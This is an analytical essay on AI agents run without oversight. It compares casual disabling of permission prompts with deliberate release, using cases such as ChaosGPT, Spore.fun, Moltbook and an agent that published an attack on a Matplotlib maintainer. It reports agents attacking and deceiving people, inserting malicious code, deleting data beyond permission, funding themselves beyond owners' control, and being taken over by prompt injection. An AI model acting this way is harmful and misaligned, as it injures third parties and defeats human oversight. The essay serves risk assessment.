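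ChaosGPT's user skipped permission prompts with an option available to every Auto-GPT user. Auto-GPT's *Usage* guide lists a `--continuous` flag that runs the agent "without user authorization", and warns that the agent may run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally allow. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes the user seeing this warning and typing "y". Continuous mode was an early equivalent of bypass mode, although The Decoder describes it as the program constantly updating itself.

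So despite its destructive goal, ChaosGPT had no more freedom than an agent run with the same flag for market research. ChaosGPT may even have been under better control than a coding agent left running overnight, because somebody was recording it and could have stopped it with Ctrl+C.

Weak ability seems to have limited ChaosGPT more than any safeguard did. GPT-3.5 accepted the role and produced slogans and search queries, but nothing suggests that ChaosGPT was close to doing anything more serious. Twitter reportedly suspended its account later that month.

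### Agents that pay for themselves

Most agents depend on somebody to pay for their computing. For example, a hypothetical agent with $300 and costs of $10 a day stops after a month unless it earns something or its owner adds money. An agent that could cover its own costs would not have this limit.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives that name to AI systems that can economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. It calls them a "near-term possibility" and doesn't claim that they fully exist yet. Its main concern is that a self-funding agent could keep running after its owner loses interest, when an ordinary agent would eventually shut down because its owner had stopped paying for it.

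The closest documented example of agents deliberately released without control is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, sell digital tokens to pay for their upkeep, and create successor agents. They run on a network that uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer where an agent can generate its own cryptographic keys. Not even the person who deployed the agent can extract those keys or sign transactions with them. That person has permanently given up some control, whereas a user in bypass mode can turn permission prompts back on.

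Market pressure eliminated some of these agents, while others survived. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study that also found that agents exploited the platform's mechanics and that descendants behaved differently from one another. Token buyers are probably the people most exposed to harm, though it is unclear how much they lost.

Sources disagree on whether anyone could stop such an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* treats an agent's autonomy as a property of the infrastructure, which was built to resist interference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) questions whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent trade and pay without human approval, but administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Both points can be right, because sealed keys protect the agent's money but don't keep its computer running. An agent that rented computing from many independent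 providers would be harder to stop, but it would have to keep paying them.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* says that people put agents on these systems to earn money. They remove human control deliberately, but not to provoke people or cause destruction.

### Hostile manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered, and some posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. The manifestos may not show what agents do when left alone, although many people took them that way. The security company Wiz found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and the news outlet 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

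*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to estimate how much people intervened. An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat usually wakes it every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but its owner can tell it to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 12 minutes, 18 minutes and 12 hours give more than 1. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5 and 36.8% scored above 1, which leaves more than a third unclear.

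Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. Three of the themes began with irregular accounts, and none began with a clearly regular one. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

The evidence that people prompted the hostile manifestos is weaker. The first known one came from an account that scored 0.88, which is in the unclear range. Hostile posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before a 44-hour shutdown to 0.14% afterward, and Li attributes the drop to owners having to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also found that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours. If people had been prompting the manifestos, those posts should have come back quickly too. The drop may have happened because the fashion had passed.

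Timing is also an imperfect guide to human involvement. An agent that wakes every four hours but often posts nothing will leave uneven gaps without any human help. Li checked the scores against other signs of manipulation, such as owners with no followers on X. These signs supported the scores, but only weakly.

A regular posting schedule doesn't show who chose the agent's goal, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that Moltbook agents get their beliefs, personality and posting habits from files written by their owners, who can use those files to promote manipulation or spam. If an agent with a hostile file posted on a regular schedule, Li's method would class it as autonomous, even though it would be a clear case of deliberate release.

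The manifestos were only forum posts, and they caused no known injury. Posts that gave instructions to other agents were more dangerous. *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the site's agent verification to run spam and prompt injection campaigns, and Li cites an estimate that 2.6% of the content included prompt injection. Some of the agents reading those posts could also read their owners' email and files. A few malicious people could therefore do harm through agents that others had left unsupervised for convenience.

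One person could also flood the site. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on a single day. Li attributes them to one operator because the median gap between their comments on the same post was 12 seconds.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

The Matplotlib agent called itself MJ Rathbun. Its GitHub account dates from 31 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). About ten days later, it submitted a code change that offered a small speed improvement. Shambaugh rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent replied with a link to its blog post, which accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

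The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine, with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still reach other people through its public blog and GitHub account.

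The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and write a blog about its work, and to schedule most of this itself. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". A permission prompt before each blog post might not have helped, since an operator who replied this way would probably have approved the posts without reading them.

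Under its standing instructions, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, not back down when it was right, support free speech and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the instructions were. OpenClaw lets agents edit the file that holds them, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub records. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This schedule is good evidence that a program was running, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from the operator. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates,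 though he gives evidence for and against each possibility.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But part of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is the opposite of what the operator seems to have meant. The operator most likely left out a "not". The denial is hard to check because nobody outside has seen the agent's private logs.

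The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article about the case that included quotes an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site later withdrew the article. The agent eventually apologized but kept submitting code to other projects. After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. It became inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

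This case falls between casual removal and deliberate release. Like people who turn off permission prompts, the operator wanted useful code and didn't want to answer the agent's messages. But the purpose of the experiment was to run an unsupervised agent on strangers' projects. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing, which is hard to explain as convenience alone.

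Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether such attacks come from a few malicious people running many agents or from many poorly supervised agents. That is true for the victims, but different measures would work in each case. Requiring approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person could help a careless operator, while a malicious one would approve the post or turn the requirement off.

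### What stopped these agents

| Case | Goal | Access | Time running | Known harm | What limited or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Destroy humanity, and four similar goals | Web, files, code and a Twitter account | Unclear | None beyond its tweets | Weak ability, then reportedly a Twitter suspension |
| Spore.fun agents | Earn money, survive and create successors | Their own wallets and social media accounts | From 2024; varied by agent | Unclear | Lack of money, for those that died out |
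| Moltbook manifestos | Usually unclear | The forum, and whatever else each owner had connected | Most common in the site's first few days | Public alarm | Possibly the shutdown or a loss of interest |
| MJ Rathbun | Fix bugs in scientific software | GitHub account, blog and a virtual machine | 59 hours without a break, and for six days after the attack | Damage to one person's reputation | Apparently its operator, at the victim's request |

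None of these cases seems to have ended because a model refused. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked through their websites. But he found no sign that MJ Rathbun's operator had used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals. A plain description of a stubborn character may have been enough to produce the attack. An operator who runs an open model on a personal computer can also avoid a company's monitoring altogether.

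Twitter's reported suspension of ChaosGPT was the only case here in which a platform decided to remove an agent, and it did little because the agent had hardly any influence. Cost and weak ability limited the agents more effectively, but both limits are likely to weaken as models become cheaper and more capable.

### The argument that one person is enough

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) that once people can build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, one person who wants destruction could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a similar case that year in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, using ChaosGPT as an example. They thought ChaosGPT had failed partly because it couldn't plan over long periods, break into computers or spread, and warned that more capable successors might be able to do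 these things.

The argument relies on large numbers. Suppose that *N* people can run a powerful agent, that a share *p* of them want a catastrophe, and that each of those has a chance *q* of causing one. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*. If three million people can run the agent and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting a catastrophe, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them does. If each such person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%. If each has a one-in-two chance, it is about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk depends heavily on what an agent would let dangerous people do, as well as on whether such people exist.

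Their attempts wouldn't be fully independent, though. They would use similar models and face similar defenses, so whatever stopped one attempt would probably stop many others. That lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, but one flaw in those defenses could also let many attempts through. The argument also depends on an agent being able to replace the money, materials and skilled helpers that a person acting alone usually lacks.

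Later gains in ability have made the argument stronger. ChaosGPT looked up a bomb and wrote two tweets. Less than three years later, MJ Rathbun found a coding task, wrote a plausible solution, researched the person who rejected it and published an attack of about 1,100 words, apparently with little help. The attack got some facts wrong but still persuaded people. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ChaosGPT lacked abilities such as breaking into computers, which OpenAI's agents have since done at Hugging Face. Self-funding agents are an early step towards surviving without an owner.

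These gains make it much more believable that one person could harass or defraud thousands of people. Shambaugh gives the example of one person using a hundred agents to gather personal information and publish false accusations. But causing a catastrophe would be harder. OpenAI's agents had a major AI company's resources behind them, and none of the individual releases described here came close to causing mass harm. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents of the time, but not very reassuring about later ones. The people behind these releases mostly wanted attention, money or useful code, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

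### Why the public record may mislead

People who release agents as a provocation usually want an audience. ChaosGPT had a YouTube video and a Twitter account within days, and Spore.fun's agents need publicity to sell their tokens. MJ Rathbun blogged about its work because its operator had told it to. Attention also encourages fakes. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. An hour or two after the Matplotlib story began to spread widely, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, though Shambaugh suspects it was an opportunist with no connection to the operator.

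Someone who wants to steal money or harm a particular person has good reason to hide the agent and its purpose. Shambaugh recognized MJ Rathbun as an AI agent before it attacked him, and its profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. A careful attacker would leave out such clues, and the victim might see only an unusually persistent person or an ordinary wave of spam. The public record therefore probably has too few quiet releases relative to theatrical ones, and it would leave out any release that succeeded without anyone realizing an agent was involved.

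## Comparing casual and deliberate removal of oversight

The most harmful deliberate releases may never become public, so a list of known cases can't show whether they do more harm than casual removal of oversight. A simple formula can at least show what the answer depends on. For each source of uncontrolled agents, over a period such as a month:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *u* × *D*

- *N* is the number of unattended runs.
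- *p* is the chance that a run attempts something harmful.
- *u* is the share of those attempts that nothing stops.
- *D* is the average damage from an attempt that nothing stops.

Expected harm is an average over many such months, and a particular month could be far better or worse. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, use a similar formula for a single agent in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapted it from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share of the debt that the bank loses, times the amount owed. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by the "blast radius", meaning how much the agent can affect. In the formula used here, *D* combines severity and blast radius, while *N* and *u* are separate because people change them when they turn prompts off.

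Two conventions keep the comparison fair. Each day of a long release counts as one run, since otherwise an agent that harasses people for a month would count the same as one that tidies a folder for an hour. *p* and *D* must also refer to the same kind of harm, because multiplying the chance of any small accident by the damage from a wiped company database would give a huge and meaningless number.

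### Evidence for each factor

Nobody has counted how many unattended runs come from casual or deliberate removal of oversight. User numbers give a rough idea of the scale of casual removal. Codex had 20 million weekly users by August, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese business news report that cites OpenAI's head of Codex. The report also cites internal OpenAI figures of about 20 million users for its coding and office-work agents combined, so many of these people may not be programmers. In June, about half of Codex's users had more than one task running at once, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). Nobody can closely watch several agents at once. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

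Estimating the number of unattended runs from the number of users takes guesswork. If 20 million people each started ten runs a week, and 1% of those runs had no person watching and no other check, there would be two million such runs a week. The ten and the 1% are made up. Anthropic's finding that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode can't replace the 1%, because it doesn't show whether anyone was watching.

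Employers can't easily count the agents on their own computers either. Canale and Soulis (2026) say in *Detecting Shadow AI* that an agent is hard to spot because it looks much like any other program that contacts an online service and runs commands. They built a detector for Windows, and in a small test with artificial agents, about one in three scans detected an agent that was active only occasionally. Counts of deliberately released agents are even less certain.

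A deliberately harmful agent should attempt something harmful in nearly every run. The chance is lower for experiments like MJ Rathbun, whose operator wanted useful code. For ordinary runs, it depends on what counts as harm. Coding agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of Qu's tests, depending on the model, but every test scenario contained a hazard, and most real tasks don't.

Attempts to harm strangers must be much rarer than careless deletions, but they do happen even when an agent's owner isn't malicious. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two agents it was evaluating had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* describes the more serious incident, in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities,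 tried to deceive a software engineer and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Because these incidents happened in an official evaluation, they don't show how often such attempts occur in ordinary use.

Accidents are probably less likely to be stopped than attacks. An agent that deletes the wrong folder on its owner's laptop already has permission to do it, and in bypass mode almost nothing stops it. Even auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. An agent that attacks a stranger has to get past the stranger's passwords and spam filters, and it may lack the skill, as ChaosGPT did.

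Average damage is the hardest factor to estimate, because a few large losses can dominate it. If 9,999 accidents cost $100 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $1,100, but a small sample will usually miss the expensive one. Ordinary work can produce such an accident. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that was trying to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs on a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have torn down AI training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The known damage from deliberate releases is small, but the few documented operators are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

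### A worked example

Suppose that in one month there are 10 million unattended ordinary runs and four deliberately harmful ones. Each ordinary run has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting harm, while each deliberate run always attempts it. All numbers in this example are illustrative. On average, the ordinary runs would produce ten attempts and the deliberate runs four.

With these chances, casual removal produces more attempts than deliberate removal whenever ordinary unattended runs outnumber deliberate ones by more than a million to one. Here the ratio is 2.5 million to one. If there were 40 deliberate runs, the ratio would be 250,000 to one, and the deliberate runs would produce four times as many attempts as the ordinary ones.

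*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to chatbots. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. Some days would have several and about 37% would have none, so a single day without a harmful answer is only weak evidence that the chance is zero.

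The number of attempts matters less if one kind does far more damage than the other.

| Assumptions for the month | Expected harm from casual removal | Expected harm from deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds and does $1,000 of damage | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| The same, but each deliberate attempt does $10,000 of damage | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Also, 10% of casual attempts and 90% of deliberate ones fail | $9,000 | $4,000 |
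| Also, each successful deliberate attempt does $100,000 of damage | $9,000 | $40,000 |

If every attempt succeeds, deliberate release causes more harm than casual removal once it does more than 2.5 times as much damage per attempt. With the failure rates in the table, that threshold rises to 22.5 times. The answer changes at every step of the table, and none of the changes is larger than the uncertainty about these numbers.

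One in a million is probably far too low for accidents such as a deleted folder. At one in 10,000, the same ordinary runs would produce 1,000 attempts. If every attempt succeeded, the deliberate ones would cause more total harm only if each did more than 250 times the damage of an accident. Casual removal therefore looks like the larger source of everyday losses under most plausible numbers. For serious harm to strangers, the chance per ordinary run could be one in a million or one in a billion, and there is no evidence to show which is closer.

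### One flaw in many runs at once

Ordinary users mostly rely on the same few models. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, and a defect at one of these companies could spread to everything built on its models. Many of the report's contributors work in insurance, and the lead author's company underwrites AI risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also treats dependence on a few model and cloud companies as a single point of failure.

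The one-in-a-million chance is therefore closer to one shared number than to millions of separate ones. If a bad update raises it to one in a thousand, the 10 million ordinary runs produce 10,000 attempts a month instead of ten. Casual removal then produces more attempts than deliberate removal once ordinary runs outnumber deliberate ones by a thousand to one. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, expected harm from casual removal rises from $9,000 to $9 million, while expected harm from deliberate release stays at $40,000.

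A quick repair would limit the number of attempts. If the maker withdrew the update after one day, about 333,000 runs would have used it and produced about 333 attempts, which is still more than thirty times the number in a normal month. Because everyone shares the same model, a single fix can also protect them all.

Casual removal has much more room to get worse than deliberate release, because it involves a large pool of runs that are nearly all harmless today. An agent deliberately released to cause harm already attempts it in every run, so the chance of an attempt can't rise a thousandfold. Operators of these agents use the same models as everyone else, so a new way around refusals or a more capable model could make all their attempts more successful or more damaging at once. But the number of attempts still depends on how many people want to cause harm, and a software update doesn't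 change that.

A shared flaw also makes past months a poor guide to the risk. Suppose that in one month out of a thousand the chance rises to one in a thousand for everybody. The long-run average doubles, from ten attempts a month to about twenty, but the other 999 months look exactly as before. Nagaraj and Lee show formally that if each agent runs on its own model, faults average out as the number of agents grows. If all the agents share one model, the losses in the worst cases never fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. Their proof applies to an idealized population with inputs they chose, so it shows why the danger doesn't average out but doesn't estimate its size.

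A maker would probably notice and investigate a thousandfold change before release, since a one-in-a-thousand fault would cause about ten failures in 10,000 realistic test runs. A one-in-100,000 fault would cause no failures in about 90% of tests of that size, but about 100 failures across 10 million real runs. Faults that are too rare to show up in tests but still cause many failures in use may therefore be a more realistic worry than a dramatic jump.

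Angell and colleagues showed that a small test can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They gave language models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a fraudulent email. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, but with 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could also change the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more. These were small chatbots answering harmful requests, so the figures don't transfer to coding agents at work, but they make it plausible that a small change in what an agent reads could multiply a tiny risk many times over.

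Using several companies' models would help less than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program in three languages. Many versions failed in the same places. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reviews research suggesting that models agree with one another more as they become more capable. Both findings concern mistakes in code and answers, so they don't prove that different agents would take the same harmful action.

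Auto mode adds another shared component, because the classifier now checks most new users' actions by default. If it normally misses 17% of dangerous actions, a fault that made it miss all of them would let about six times as many through. That increase is much smaller than a thousandfold rise in attempts, but the two could happen together. Models acting as judges tend to favor models that resemble them, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, so a classifier from the same family as the agent might share the agent's blind spots.

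### Three objections

Users who turn off prompts still interrupt the agent, and some run it inside a sandbox. One commenter uses *--dangerously-skip-permissions* only in a container, where the agent can reach nothing else. Bypass sessions therefore shouldn't all be treated as unattended runs. If 60 of every 100 had someone watching and another 20 had a sound sandbox, only 20 would belong in *N*. That would cut the casual total to a fifth, which is enough to reverse a close comparison but makes little difference to a lopsided one.

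The real reduction is probably smaller. In Anthropic's records, even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns, and Wu's survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom added safeguards to compensate. A sandbox also protects only the systems it keeps the agent out of. Wang and colleagues explain that Replit's agent deleted a live database in 2025 because its sandbox settings let it write to live systems during development. Companies also increasingly want agents to run unattended. Anthropic's customer Nuro, for example, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave finished code changes for the morning.

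Interruption also can't undo a password leak. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is permanent, detecting or reversing an action can't make up for failing to prevent it. They assume that a reviewer can't intercept the action in time, which is realistic for somebody watching commands scroll past but not for somebody who reads a prompt before the command runs.

Another objection is that the prompts stopped almost nothing, so turning them off can't have caused much harm. Wang and colleagues say that constant approvals turn people into "OK-button machines", and a commenter on the LessWrong post, who estimates getting 100 requests an hour, approves them without looking closely.

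That depends on what would have happened with the prompts on. In the first row of the table, casual removal produces $10,000 of expected harm. If someone had been at the keyboard for every run and refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the prompts would have prevented only $1,360 of it. That is less than the $4,000 from deliberate release, so the comparison reverses. This is a strong objection for people who stay at their desks, but it applies only to the harm added by turning off prompts, not to the total harm from poorly supervised agents.

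It's much weaker for overnight runs, because a prompt makes the agent wait, which people who leave agents running overnight want to avoid. Suppose the waiting cut the agent's work by 90%, and the owner then refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands that remained. About 9% of the original harm would still happen, so turning off the prompts would account for about $9,100 of the $10,000.

The last objection is that the worst outcome matters far more than the number of cases. If one person who wants destruction could be enough to cause a catastrophe, as Bengio argues, and a catastrophe is a billion times worse than a deleted folder, then comparing ordinary accidents is irrelevant.

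The formula can include catastrophes, but its inputs then become impossible to check. If ten operators a year try to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the total chance is about 0.1% a year. If there are also 100 million unattended ordinary runs a year, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the total from casual removal is 0.01%, a tenth of the deliberate figure. At one in ten billion, it is 1%, ten times the deliberate figure. No test or incident record can distinguish between those two probabilities.

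Deliberate release may still be the greater danger, because a person who wants a catastrophe can pick a suitable target, keep trying and get around obstacles, while an accident requires many steps to go wrong without anyone directing them. That reasoning is weaker for agents that can act on their own plans. The Mythos 5 agent in the British evaluation pursued a deceptive plan that nobody had approved, although it did not come close to causing a catastrophe. Bengio himself thinks people could also build a dangerous system unwittingly, for example when companies competing for customers give their systems more autonomy.

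Frequent small harms could also make a catastrophe worse. The LessWrong post points out that a good worldwide response to a pandemic would depend on resilient digital infrastructure, which careless use of agents could weaken. It compares the situation to clearing asbestos from a roof in a country threatened by a nuclear power, where the larger danger doesn't make the smaller one safe. This indirect effect on catastrophes is plausible, but nobody has estimated it.

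### When an outsider takes over a careless user's agent

Casual removal and deliberate harm can combine when one person leaves an agent running without checks and someone else hides instructions in a message it reads. Gen Digital's *ai gone wild* describes a test in which altered input made an agent reading email run system commands, leak data and destroy files. The attack worked with default settings and needed no software flaw. Gen Digital sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and the test doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

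Suppose 100,000 unattended, always-on agents read the same hostile message. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on agents without a check succeeded 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models and 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, one attacker would control about 90 agents if they all ran the newest Claude models, or about 19,000 if they all ran GPT-5.6 Sol, without having released any agents.

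Assigning this harm to either source alone would be misleading. The attacker had agents to take over only because their owners were careless, and most of those agents would have gone on sorting email without the attack. Stopping either the attacker or the carelessness would prevent the harm, so counting it under both would count it twice, and it is best counted separately.

Nagaraj and Lee add that a bad update arrives at a random time, whereas an attacker chooses when and whom to attack. A large group of agents on one model is also an attractive target, because the possible gain grows with the number of agents while the cost of finding a working attack may hardly change. For example, an attack that costs $50,000 to develop, works on 1% of agents and earns $10 from each would break even at 500,000 agents. Below that number, a criminal who wants money has no reason to attack. So as more people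 leave agents unattended, attacks become more profitable, and each run becomes more likely to do something harmful even if the agent's owner changes nothing.
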